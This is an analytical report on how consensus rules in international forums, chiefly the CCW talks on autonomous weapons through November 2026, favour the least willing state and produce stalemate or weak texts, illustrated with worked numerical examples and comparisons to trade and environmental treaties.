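# Consensus rules, stalemate and weak outcomes in international AI forums

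## How states decide in the forums that deal with AI

Governments try to agree on common rules for artificial intelligence (AI) at international conferences, in United Nations bodies and at summits. Some of these forums deal with weapons that select their own targets, others with the safety of the most capable AI models or with military uses of AI. Hardly any can impose a rule on a government against its will. Many act only when no participant objects, and most of the others issue texts that each government is free to sign or ignore.

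Diplomats and campaigners have complained for years that consensus rules lead to deadlock or to agreements too mild to change much. Defenders reply that a security agreement without the main military powers is not worth much, and that those powers take part because nobody can outvote them. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing the procedures, partly because "consensus" means broad agreement in ordinary English but something narrower in diplomacy.

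### Consensus, unanimity, votes and signatures

States decide by consensus when they take a decision without a vote and no participant formally objects. A request for a vote also counts as an objection, according to *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), a paper from the UN's disarmament office. Because nobody has to express support, a state can "join consensus" on a text it partly dislikes and put its complaints on the record. In July 2025, a UN working group on the security of information technology adopted its final report by consensus. The United States then dissociated itself from four paragraphs, objecting to references to gender and to the UN's development goals, but the report still stood.

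Unanimity means that every state votes yes. A 2018 UN conference on small arms adopted its outcome document by 98 votes to none, with no abstentions. Ebo and Prizeman do not count this as strict consensus, because two states had objected to paragraphs on ammunition and the conference had voted on those paragraphs separately.

Under majority voting, a text passes when enough states vote for it, even if others object. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria formally objected to the draft Arms Trade Treaty at a conference where adoption required consensus, and the conference president ruled that there was no consensus. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

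Under open endorsement, a host drafts a text and each state chooses whether to sign, so one state's refusal does not stop the others from signing. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration, and France published it with the names of about sixty signatories.

A veto is the power of one participant to stop a decision. In the UN Security Council, only the five permanent members have one. Strict consensus gives every participating state a veto, although a small state may find it harder to use. Under majority voting or open endorsement, no state has a veto, but a host that badly wants a particular government's signature may still write the text to suit that government.

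### The forums and what they can produce

Five forums or series of forums matter most in this report. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties meet in Geneva, is the main venue for talks on autonomous weapon systems, which can identify, select and engage targets without a human operator intervening. The General Assembly includes all UN members. The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and reached New Delhi in 2026. A separate series on military AI, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), began in The Hague in 2023. The G7 is a group of seven large industrial democracies, and the European Union also attends its meetings.

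| Forum | Participants | How it decides | What it can produce | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | 128 parties | Consensus | Protocols on particular weapons, reports, mandates | Protocols bind the states that accept them |
| UN General Assembly | 193 member states | Majority vote, or no vote if nobody asks for one | Resolutions, treaty texts | Resolutions generally recommend; treaties bind the states that join |
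| AI summits | Governments the host invites | Open endorsement | Declarations | None |
| REAIM summits | Governments the host invites | Open endorsement | Calls to action, guidelines | None |
| G7 | Seven states and the EU | Consensus among members | Communiqués, voluntary codes | None |

General Assembly committees differ a good deal in how often they vote. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted on 49 of the 63 drafts it adopted at the session that opened in 2025. The committee on economic matters, under the same rules, generally adopts its resolutions by consensus.

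A binding text, usually a treaty, creates obligations under international law only for states that have consented to it. A non-binding text states intentions, and a government that ignores it may face political consequences but does not break any law.

Whether a text is legally binding does not depend on whether states adopt it by vote or by consensus. The General Assembly adopted a binding treaty on the arms trade by vote, while a 2001 conference on small arms adopted a political programme by consensus, though states had first envisaged a legally binding instrument. Consensus gives a non-binding text some extra weight, because diplomats treat it as "agreed language" and reuse it in later documents without renegotiating it. According to Ebo and Prizeman, they are less likely to do this with wording that passed by vote or from which a state dissociated itself.

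### How the CCW is built

Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, puts the number of CCW parties at 128. The CCW, the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), is a framework convention. Its main articles cover joining, amending and leaving the treaty, and separate protocols contain the rules on weapons. Three protocols date from 1980 and cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. The parties added a protocol on blinding lasers in 1995 and one on explosive remnants of war in 2003.

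A state that joins the convention must accept at least two of its protocols and can accept others later. A new protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have accepted it, and it binds only the states that accept it. As a result, the number of parties varies considerably. In January 2021 the convention had 125 parties and the protocol on explosive remnants of war had 96, according to *Majorities, Not Consensus* (Rosert, 2021), a policy brief from the University of Hamburg's peace research institute.

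A party that dislikes a proposed protocol can stay out of it, as any state can with any treaty. Under consensus, it can also block the protocol's adoption, even though the protocol would not bind it if it stayed out. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) contrasts this with disarmament forums where no single country has that power.

According to UNODA, the UN disarmament office, the parties meet every year and hold a review conference every five years on how the convention is working. The seventh review conference took place in November 2026. Between these meetings, a Group of Governmental Experts has done much of the work on autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) of that year's CCW meeting records that the review conference of December 2016 decided to establish the group as "open-ended", which in UN usage means that every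 party may attend. Despite the group's name, its sessions are meetings of government delegations. It reports to the parties by consensus and cannot adopt a protocol itself.

The group's mandate is the agreed instruction that sets out what it may do and by when. Diplomats fight over single words in mandates, and the 2023 one helps show why. The parties told the group to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", and to do so "without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). "Consider and formulate" is weaker than "negotiate", which would commit the parties to bargaining over a text they intend to adopt. "Elements" are parts from which someone might later build a draft. An "instrument" could be a treaty or a mere declaration, and "without prejudging its nature" keeps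 both possibilities open. "By consensus" gives every party a veto over whatever the group writes.

By September 2026, 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Seventy of them were CCW parties, more than half of all parties to the convention. But a new mandate also needs consensus, and the November review conference did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the parties instead decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

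### What the written rules contain

Article 8 of the convention, which covers new protocols and amendments, does not contain the word "consensus". Any party may propose a protocol on a weapon that the existing ones do not cover. The UN Secretary-General then asks the parties whether to hold a conference, and must convene one if a majority of at least eighteen agrees. At the conference, the states present "may agree" on additional protocols, to be "adopted in the same manner as this Convention". The procedure for adopting a protocol therefore depends on how states adopted the convention itself in 1980.

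The rules of procedure add little. The decision-making chapter of the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) consists of one sentence, Rule 34, under which the conference takes its decisions "in accordance with Article 8". The rule sets no voting threshold and does not require consensus.

Negotiators adopted the CCW without a vote in 1980, but Rosert argues that they did so because they could not agree on how to vote, rather than out of harmony. Later conferences treated this as a precedent. According to her summary, the UN Office of Legal Affairs advised in 1995 that a procedure arising from a failure to decide does not create a rule for later decisions, and that the conference is free to choose another. Consensus in the CCW is therefore a tradition rather than a formal rule.

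Rosert also thinks that a majority could change the tradition, because the change would be a procedural decision and Rule 18 sets the quorum at a majority of the participating parties. This step seems weaker than the rest of her argument, since a quorum is how many states must be present to take decisions, not how many must agree. The 2006 draft allows a conference to amend or suspend its rules "by a decision of the Conference", so how the conference must decide again depends on Rule 34 and, through it, on Article 8.

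Rule 52 of the draft gives her reading some support. It allows a conference to waive the 24-hour notice for a motion to suspend a rule "if no representative objects". The drafters evidently knew how to write an explicit no-objection test, and they did not write one into Rule 34. Still, if a majority tried to introduce voting while one party objected, the text would not clearly settle which side was right.

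### From aspiration to requirement

Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office discussed this gap between text and practice in a 2026 article in the *First Committee Monitor*, which covers the General Assembly's disarmament committee. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) quotes her argument that consensus in the CCW "has gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement" without which nothing can happen. She argues that such a system invites strategic exploitation because anyone able to withhold agreement gains "disproportionate leverage".

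A chair who fails to get consensus can still call a vote if the forum treats consensus as an aspiration, and a state that holds out knows this. If the forum requires consensus, failure to agree leaves the existing situation in place, which may be exactly what the objecting state wants.

UN disarmament bodies have worked under both strict and softer consensus rules for decades. When the General Assembly set up the present bodies in 1978, it required the one that became the Conference on Disarmament to work by consensus, but told the Disarmament Commission only to make "every effort" towards consensus "in so far as possible". The evidence that Ebo and Prizeman collect suggests that states tend to treat the softer rule as strict in practice. At review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the president may put a disputed question to a vote after a 48-hour delay, and a two-thirds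 majority can carry it. No conference has adopted a decision this way, although those of 2015 and 2022 both closed without a substantive outcome. States adopted the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons by a vote. They have since taken every decision at their three meetings by consensus, even though their rules also permit voting.

These cases fit Issar's claim that a habit can become as rigid as a rule. It is harder to confirm that this happened "gradually", as she puts it, in the CCW, because according to Rosert the parties have worked by consensus from the beginning. They also had a reason to, since the convention's preamble stresses that it is desirable to bring in all states, "especially the militarily significant States", and Ebo and Prizeman say consensus makes it easier for such states to take part. We can only guess whether any of them would walk out after losing a vote.

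The clearer support for Issar is how early in a meeting states now object. In *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW*, Acheson (2022) complained that "consensus is wielded as veto" after Russia, in Acheson's account, overrode the priorities of nearly all the other parties. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that in November 2024 Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only if the parties restricted the participation of observers, so the annual meeting went ahead informally. Two years later Russia set similar conditions at the annual meetings on mines and on explosive remnants of war, this time over the European Union's statements about Ukraine. According to Løvold, both meetings ended before the parties had adopted an agenda.

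## Why agreement by all favours the least willing state

If one objection can stop a decision, a text can be no stronger than the least willing state will tolerate. The political scientist Arild Underdal stated this idea in general form in a 1980 book on north-east Atlantic fisheries. It is known as the law of the least ambitious program, and Hovi and Sprinz (2006) quote his wording in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*.

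The law applies when states can manage a problem internationally only through "agreement among all significant parties involved" and when they consider the measure "only on its own merits", without trading it against something else. Under those conditions, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

Underdal assumed that governments judge a proposal only by the gains and losses they expect for themselves. He treated this as a useful simplification and accepted that arguments, payments or pressure sometimes move a reluctant government. In 1998 he added that only "pivotal" parties, those an agreement cannot do without, have a veto in practice. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change entered into force although the United States had repudiated it, so even a superpower is not always pivotal.

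Under strict consensus every participant is pivotal, including, in the CCW, states with no autonomous weapons at all.

### Weak texts of different kinds

A lowest-common-denominator outcome is an agreement no stronger than what the least willing participant whose consent is required will accept. The term does not cover every disappointing text, since a text can disappoint for other reasons.

In a compromise near the middle, each side gives something up, and the text depends on what each of the main parties wants. In a lowest-common-denominator outcome, only the most reluctant state's position affects the text, which would stay the same even if the keener states wanted a much stronger agreement.

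Negotiators may also choose deliberately ambiguous words, which strict states can read strictly and reluctant states can read loosely, so that everyone signs. The word "instrument" in the 2023 CCW mandate is an example. Governments find out how strong such a text is only when they start to apply it.

Readers often cannot tell from the final text alone which of these happened. They also need the earlier drafts and some evidence of what each delegation would have refused.

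### A worked example

Suppose five states are negotiating how strictly to limit a military technology, on a scale from 0 (no restriction, which is the status quo) to 1 (a complete ban). Each state has an ideal strictness and dislikes a text more the further it is from that ideal in either direction.

State E's ideal is 0.1, so a text of 0.2 is as far from its ideal as the status quo of 0. E therefore accepts any text up to 0.2 and prefers no agreement to anything stronger. By the same reasoning, every state accepts texts up to twice its ideal.

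| State | Ideal strictness | Strictest text it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.0 (a complete ban) |
| B | 0.8 | 1.0 (a complete ban) |
| C | 0.7 | 1.0 (a complete ban) |
| D | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Under consensus, all five states must accept the text, so it can be no stricter than 0.2, even though four of them would accept 0.6. A compromise near the middle would lie around 0.56, the average of the five ideals.

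Majority rule yields 0.7, C's ideal, because C is in the middle of the group. C, D and E prefer 0.7 to any stricter text, and A, B and C prefer it to any milder one. But D and E both prefer no agreement to a text of 0.7, so they have reason to stay out of the treaty.

The figure of 0.2 is a maximum. E would rather have 0.1, and bargaining determines where the text ends up between the two. Hovi and Sprinz show that the order of voting can matter when neither side can make a credible take-it-or-leave-it offer. For example, there might be two drafts, one at 0.1 and one at 0.18. If the chair puts 0.1 to a vote first, the other states can block it, because they know that E will still prefer 0.18 to nothing. If 0.18 comes first, E can block it and wait for the others to settle for 0.1. The gap is small here, but a chair who controls the order of voting has some influence even under a strict veto.

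### When the veto protects a strong rule

The main objection to Underdal's law is that the status quo is often not the weakest option available, as it is in the example. The law assumes that if states fail to agree, each goes back to deciding for itself. Hovi and Sprinz argue that in an established organisation, failure to agree usually leaves the existing rules in force, and the veto then helps whichever side prefers those rules.

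At the European Union's treaty conference of 1996–97, a group of governments led by the United Kingdom wanted to limit some effects of the European Court of Justice's rulings. Their programme would have meant less cooperation than keeping the existing arrangements, and it failed because changes to the treaty required unanimity. Similarly, any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed the sanctions on Iraq after its invasion of Kuwait in 1990, but once the sanctions were in place, any permanent member could block their removal.

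Consensus therefore protects the status quo, but it does not always produce weak rules. For autonomous weapons, protecting the status quo currently means keeping rules weak, because no treaty specifically covers them. If the CCW parties ever adopted a strict protocol, a government that wanted to weaken it would need consensus, just as supporters of such a protocol do now.

Many international bodies can vote, but this may matter less than it seems because, as in the disarmament bodies, states often don't use their right to call a vote. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce figures from a database of environmental regimes in which the formal rules prescribed unanimity or consensus in 47% of cases, while states used one or the other in practice in 79%.

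### What makes a reluctant state accept more

The law assumes that states judge a measure only on its own merits, and most ways around it begin by removing that condition. The simplest is to offer the least willing state something in return for its agreement. In the example, a text of 0.5 is 0.4 from E's ideal, while the status quo is only 0.1 from it, so the others would have to offer E something worth at least the difference of 0.3.

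The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a fund of this kind. Industrialised countries pay into it, and developing countries and former communist economies draw on it to phase the chemicals out. In general, though, some states need more persuading than others. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, point out that a single multilateral agreement wastes incentives because it offers the same terms to states with very different costs of compliance. Separate deals with each state can fix this, but they take more negotiating.

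Paying a reluctant state to agree probably works better for pollution than for weapons. A government that cannot afford cleaner technology can accept money to buy it, but one that expects autonomous weapons to give it an advantage over its rivals would want compensation for giving up that advantage, and those rivals may be the last states willing to pay.

A package deal covers several issues, so a state can accept a text it dislikes on one in return for a gain on another. The CCW's expert group has little to trade because its mandate covers only autonomous weapons. Packages can also strengthen a blocking coalition. In the Doha Round of trade talks, which began in 2001, developing countries combined their demands on many issues. According to Steinberg's *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* (2009), this made it harder for richer states to split the group by offering one member a concession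 on the single issue it cared about.

A worsening status quo can also raise the limit. Suppose an arms race made having no rules as bad for E as a text 0.3 from its ideal. E would then accept a text of up to 0.4, and so would every other state. If the status quo got even worse, E might accept more than 0.6, and D would then set the limit.

However, the situation has to get worse for the reluctant state in particular. If an accident alarms A, B, C and D but not E, the maximum stays at 0.2. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf noticed a similar problem in the European Community of the 1980s. He argued that policies tend to become outdated as circumstances change, but that under unanimity they remain in place as long as a single member still prefers them.

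Some states give way because they do not want to be seen blocking alone. In the 1980s the United Kingdom was the least ambitious member state in European negotiations on pollution from large power plants. Other governments compensated its allies until it was the only one still opposed, and it then made concessions and accepted the directive. Hovi and Sprinz contrast this with the talks on catalytic converters for cars, where the reluctant governments were numerous enough to hold out. An ambitious agreement became possible only after the European Community moved from unanimity to majority voting.

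Governments also differ in how much they mind being isolated. Russia's readiness to hold up whole CCW meetings over points of procedure suggests that some states mind it fairly little, at least on this subject.

The remaining possibility is that the other states can turn to another forum. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty could turn to the General Assembly. This did not persuade the three objecting states, but it limited the effect of their objection to little more than a short delay. An outside option changes a reluctant state's position only if that state would be worse off if the others went ahead without it and believes that they will.

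### How powerful states can use a rule of equality

The best-known case of such a threat comes from trade. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty, and its 1995 successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), have mostly worked by consensus. Formally, a small country could block a decision as easily as the United States could. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002), by the American law professor Richard Steinberg, examines what happened in practice.

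He distinguished law-based bargaining from power-based bargaining. In law-based bargaining, consensus produces roughly balanced results that leave no state worse off. In power-based bargaining, states apply pressure unrelated to the procedural rules, and the results are lopsided and may leave some members worse off than before. He found that trade rounds began with law-based bargaining and closed with power-based bargaining, and that the binding rules came from the closing stage. The United States and the European Community dominated the agenda throughout.

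Steinberg also explained why powerful states kept a rule that gave every state a veto. The consensus procedure generates information that powerful states use when they set the agenda, and it preserves the principle that sovereign states are equal. He called the arrangement "organized hypocrisy".

A state with a veto can still end up worse off, as the end of the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO, shows. According to Steinberg, the United States and the European Community decided in 1991 on a plan they at first called "the power play". They would leave the GATT of 1947, which obliged them to give all other members their most favourable tariffs. They would then sign a new treaty, nearly identical in substance, and extend its benefits only to countries that accepted the entire WTO package, including several agreements that most developing countries had previously refused.

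A developing country could still say no, but it then risked losing access to the world's two largest markets. In the terms of the worked example, the United States and the European Community made the status quo so much worse for the reluctant states that they would accept a text far beyond their old limits.

The main objection to this account is that the distribution of economic power it describes has since changed, and Steinberg himself supplied much of the evidence for this in 2009. The United States accounted for about 65% of GATT members' combined economic output in the early years, but less than 40% by 1973. Since 1995 developing countries have been united enough to block agreements. The United States and the European Union have also signed many bilateral and regional trade agreements that guarantee their partners market access whatever happens at the WTO. They can no longer threaten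 those partners with exclusion, so they cannot repeat the manoeuvre of 1991.

Some vetoes are still stronger than others. According to *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005), members differ in their ability to keep up an objection, and consensus makes change difficult in general.

For AI, it matters a good deal which side has the power. In the Uruguay Round, the strongest members wanted an agreement and the weaker ones were reluctant. In the talks on autonomous weapons, Russia and the United States are among the objectors, and the states asking for a treaty have no comparable threat to use against them. Steinberg's mechanism is of little use to those states. If anything, it suggests that a powerful objector can sustain a veto more easily than a weak one.

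### Letting states opt in

A host that uses open endorsement does not need to satisfy E. Suppose each of the five states signs if it prefers the text to the status quo, and the text applies only to those that sign. States that sign a stricter text then commit to more, but fewer states sign.

One rough measure of a text's effect is its strictness multiplied by the share of the relevant capability that its signatories hold. If each of the five states holds a share of 0.2, a complete ban signed by A, B and C scores 0.60, three times as much as the text that all five accept. But suppose that A and B hold only 0.05 each, C holds 0.10, and the reluctant states D and E hold 0.40 each. The ban and the consensus text then both score 0.20, and the highest score, 0.36, comes from a text with a strictness of 0.6, which D signs but E does not.

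| Text | Signatories | Effect with equal shares | Effect with unequal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | A, B, C, D | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | A, B, C | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Weakening a text to gain a signature is sometimes sensible, provided the signatory matters enough. Weakening it from 1.0 to 0.6 brings in D and, with unequal shares, nearly doubles the effect. Weakening it further to 0.2 brings in E but loses the whole gain, even though E has as much capability as D.

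The measure assumes that signatories comply and that a state's decision to sign does not depend on who else signs. But a state may stay out because it benefits from the others' restraint anyway, a problem that the economists Scott Barrett and William Nordhaus have modelled. The measure also counts restraint that signatories would have shown without the text.

### Breadth against depth

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, defined depth as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this definition, a declaration that asks governments to continue their existing policies has no depth, however many of them sign it.

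Downs and colleagues were answering scholars who had found that states mostly comply with treaties even though hardly anyone enforces them. They compared this finding to a mistake by an imaginary school board member. She attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestra rehearsals by 75%, and hears roughly the same small number of wrong notes in both. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking the possibility that the under-rehearsed orchestras switched to easier music. Governments can likewise comply with their treaties by agreeing only to what they find easy.

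The formal argument concerns two states that would both gain from lower tariffs, but each would gain more by cheating while the other complied. Only the threat of returning to high tariffs for some time after a violation holds the agreement together. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In the numerical example, both states start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs the threat of two periods of punishment. Even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

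The breadth of membership matters because governments differ in how often they will be tempted to defect. Downs and colleagues cite the Mediterranean Plan, an anti-pollution scheme whose members reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, after which pollution increased. A smaller group that left out the states most likely to defect might be able to set and enforce a higher standard, and they thought this might be why many deeply cooperative regimes have few members. In 1996 they said they did not know whether this trade-off between breadth and depth was real.

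Two years later, *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, by the same three scholars, gave a rational-choice argument for starting with a small membership and expanding later. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) sets out a simplified version of their model, in which eleven states are ranked from most to least cooperative and the members vote on one policy for the whole group. If all eleven join, they adopt the policy the sixth state wants. If only the five most cooperative join, they adopt the third's, which is much stricter.

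Gilligan objects that the trade-off between wide membership and strict commitments follows from assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. The Montreal Protocol did not require this, and the Kyoto Protocol gave its members different emission targets. If a treaty lets a reluctant state do less, the others do not have to lower their own standards to bring it in.

He gives an example with five states that pollute a shared environment. Without a treaty, four would emit 1 unit each and the fifth would emit 2. In a treaty among all five, the fifth state cuts its pollution only to 1.34, but the others cut theirs by more in return, and the total falls from 6 units to about 2.2. If the four leave the fifth out, the total is about 3.5. Three of the four also make smaller cuts than they would in the broader treaty, because they get nothing from the fifth state in exchange.

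Gilligan acknowledges a weakness in the model. He assumes that a refusal by any invited state stops the treaty for that round, so no state is tempted to stay out and benefit from the others' efforts. In his own example, the fifth state would be better off outside the treaty.

How far the objection applies to AI depends on the kind of rule states want. Limits on quantities can easily vary by country, but a ban on a type of weapon normally binds every party alike, and a summit declaration offers every state the same text. The assumption of a single policy is therefore more accurate for bans and declarations, and the trade-off is more likely to apply to them.

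Treaty records only partly support the idea of a general trade-off between depth and participation. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues analysed more than 200 global environmental treaties in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013). Treaties with more specific obligations had fewer ratifications, as one would expect if governments prefer commitments they can interpret for themselves. Provisions for monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect, while financial or technical assistance and dispute settlement procedures were associated with more ratifications.

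Bernauer and colleagues conclude that governments need not always weaken a treaty to attract more members. They concede, however, that some of the hardest problems may never be negotiated, or may never produce a treaty. Their data cannot include proposals that a reluctant state blocked before there was a treaty to ratify, and these may be the cases that matter most in a forum that works by consensus.

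## Stalemate: thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a treaty. The CCW parties took up the subject in November 2013, and in November 2026 they agreed to discuss it for two more years. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, explains the delay by saying, "Diplomats are very slow." Campaigners in the same article blame obstruction, largely by Russia. The talks mainly need more time if Meyer is right, but the campaigners' account implies that the obstructing states want the delay.

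### Stalemate, slow progress and delay

A process is in stalemate when states keep returning to the decision they created it to prepare and keep failing to reach it for much the same reason. Long talks can still make progress if each round settles something that earlier rounds left open. Negotiators took about twelve years, from 1980 to 1992, to write the Chemical Weapons Convention in a Geneva forum that also worked by consensus, and they produced a complete ban and a system of inspections.

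Deliberate delay is only one possible cause of stalemate. Two sides that are both in a hurry can also get stuck if they want incompatible things. Showing that a state is delaying on purpose takes evidence of its intentions, or at least of conduct that substantive disagreement does not explain well. A state that likes the status quo may prefer endless talks to an open breakdown, because a breakdown would encourage other states to negotiate elsewhere.

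The definition is awkward to apply to the CCW because the reluctant states help write every mandate. The parties told the first meeting on autonomous weapons only to discuss the subject, a mandate that almost any meeting would fulfil. So it makes sense to ask both whether each body fulfilled its mandate and whether the parties came any closer to deciding on negotiations.

### From four days of discussion to "elements"

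| Date | Body | Decision or result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Annual meeting of the parties | A four-day informal meeting in 2014 to "discuss" autonomous weapons |
| 2014–2016 | Informal meetings of experts | Three rounds of discussion, one each year |
| December 2016 | Fifth Review Conference | A Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017 |
| November 2019 | Annual meeting | Endorsement of eleven guiding principles |
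| December 2021 | Sixth Review Conference | More expert talks, but no mandate to negotiate |
| November 2023 | Annual meeting | A mandate to formulate "elements of an instrument" |
| September 2026 | Group of Governmental Experts | A report containing such elements, adopted by consensus |
| November 2026 | Seventh Review Conference | Two more years of talks, but no mandate to negotiate a treaty |

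The 2013 mandate did not commit any government to anything. The French chair was to report on the discussion under his own responsibility, so no delegation had to agree with his conclusions. This was probably a sensible way to begin, since few governments had worked out a position on the subject.

When the expert group first met in 2017, Russia argued that the main problem in discussing autonomous weapons was the lack of working examples. An analyst told Defense One (2017) that Russia's resistance should not have surprised anyone, because Russia stresses in many forums that sovereign nations are free to choose their own military course. The argument about missing examples soon became harder to make. According to a UN report cited by Fortune (2021), a Turkish-made drone, the Kargu-2, had probably tracked and targeted fleeing fighters in one engagement during Libya's civil war. Russia continued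 to oppose new rules, which suggests that its opposition had never depended on the lack of examples.

In November 2018 the parties failed to move talks on autonomous weapons to a higher level, mainly because of Russia and a few other countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks Move on Killer Robots Ban*. The expert group's meeting time also fell, from ten days in 2018 to seven in 2019.

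The group did agree on ten guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh, on human-machine interaction, in 2019. Under the principles, international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Other principles cover legal reviews of new weapons, the risk of terrorists acquiring them, and the need to avoid hampering peaceful uses of the technology.

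These principles settled one question, because afterwards no party could easily claim that autonomous weapons fell outside existing law. But a government could accept all eleven without changing its weapons programmes, so they had very little depth in Downs and colleagues' sense of the word. The last principle describes the CCW as an appropriate framework for the subject. States that wanted a treaty and states that did not want one could both accept this, but it suited the latter better because they had a veto in the CCW.

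After eight years of discussion, the parties properly took up the decision on negotiations at the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. They had asked the expert group for recommendations in time for the conference, but the group could not agree on any of substance. The five-day conference then failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate, so the talks failed by either standard. Amnesty International, in *Geneva*, attributed the lack of a mandate in particular to opposition from Russia and the United States, both of which were already investing heavily in such weapons.

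States renewed the group's mandate, and in 2023 they narrowed it to formulating elements of a possible agreement. The group was to report to the Seventh Review Conference and preferably finish its work by the end of 2025. The mandate left open whether the elements would end up in a treaty, so states that opposed a treaty could help write them without giving up their position.

### The Chair's drafts and the 42 states

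The Netherlands chaired the group from 2024 and used a "rolling text", a single draft that the chair revises as the talks go on. This method suits a consensus forum because delegations comment on wording that belongs to none of them and do not formally agree to anything until the end. The chair circulated several versions, including those of November 2024, May 2025, December 2025 and June 2026.

In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement on behalf of 42 states. They described the text as still "a work in progress" but a "sufficient basis for negotiations", and said they were ready to move towards negotiations within the CCW. They were not threatening to take the text to another forum, so they put little pressure on the reluctant states.

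Support grew quickly after that. Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments' positions, counted 46 supporting states by the end of 2025. Another 26 joined them at the March 2026 session, where the group of African parties also backed a legally binding instrument. Four more signed an updated version of Brazil's statement at the final session, bringing the total to the 76 states mentioned earlier. A larger group of 130 states has at some point expressed general support for a legally binding instrument.

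Under strict consensus, the increase from 46 to 76 states had no formal effect, though it would count as a breakthrough in most political settings. The states that joined were not the ones that limited how strict the text could be. In terms of the five-state example, states like C and perhaps D had announced that they would accept a stricter text, while E had not changed its position.

The reluctant states still took part in the work. At the March session, Russia spoke more often than any other country, ahead of Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil. Of the 26 most active countries, thirteen supported a legal instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position. These counts show that the opponents had not simply lost interest, but they cannot show whether a delegation was trying to improve a text or weaken it.

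On 4 September 2026, the last day of the final session, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats were unsure whether the group would agree on anything. The group adopted its report that day, but only after delegations had weakened the text. It therefore met its mandate, about eight months after the preferred date.

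### How one state can stop the work

The CCW's consensus practice covers procedure as well as substance, so a state can halt a meeting before anyone has discussed the text. At the start of each meeting, the parties adopt an agenda, confirm the rules of procedure and settle the organisation of work (roughly, the timetable). An objection to any of these can hold up the rest. Delegations may still talk informally, but they cannot take formal decisions until they resolve the dispute.

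A state can try to keep a subject off the agenda, as the United States did in the UN Disarmament Commission in April 2026. Flatoff (2026), in *UN Disarmament Commission Suspends Meeting over U.S. Objections*, reports that the American delegation refused to have emerging technology on the agenda and called for removing the working group on it, saying the commission was the wrong forum. The commission suspended its opening meeting. A state can also withhold consent to an agenda it has no particular objection to in order to get something else, as Russia did in the CCW in November.

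Observers are an easy target for this second tactic. International organisations and campaign groups attend CCW meetings and by long practice may speak, but they take no part in decisions. They cannot block a proposal to restrict them and have to rely on friendly governments to object.

Mandates also give a reluctant state leverage because they expire. The expert group's mandate ended in 2026, so without a new one the work on autonomous weapons in the CCW would have stopped. States that wanted a treaty therefore had to choose between a weak mandate and none, while a state that did not want a treaty could accept either.

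The deadline also favours the side that opposes a decision, because a review conference lasts five days and the other side has to get agreement before the delegations go home. In November 2026 the talks ran through Friday night. By half past three on Saturday morning, according to Løvold, supporters of a treaty had given up the word "negotiate" and much else. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

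Delegates suspected a "two-level game", in which a negotiator uses limits at home as an argument abroad. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that someone who visibly cannot concede can be in a stronger position than someone who can. There is also little time late on a Friday night to ask a capital for new instructions. However, the claim about instructions comes from hallway conversations, and Løvold was writing in the newsletter of Lex International, which advocates a treaty. It is hard to know whether the delegation was bluffing.

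### The dispute over observers in November 2026

The quarrel that disrupted the Seventh Review Conference began the week before it opened. On 12 and 13 November, parties to the CCW's protocols on explosive remnants of war and on mines and booby traps held their annual meetings. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026), which quotes the UN's transcripts, reports that Russia refused to accept the agenda, the rules of procedure or the organisation of work unless the parties restricted when and how observers could speak.

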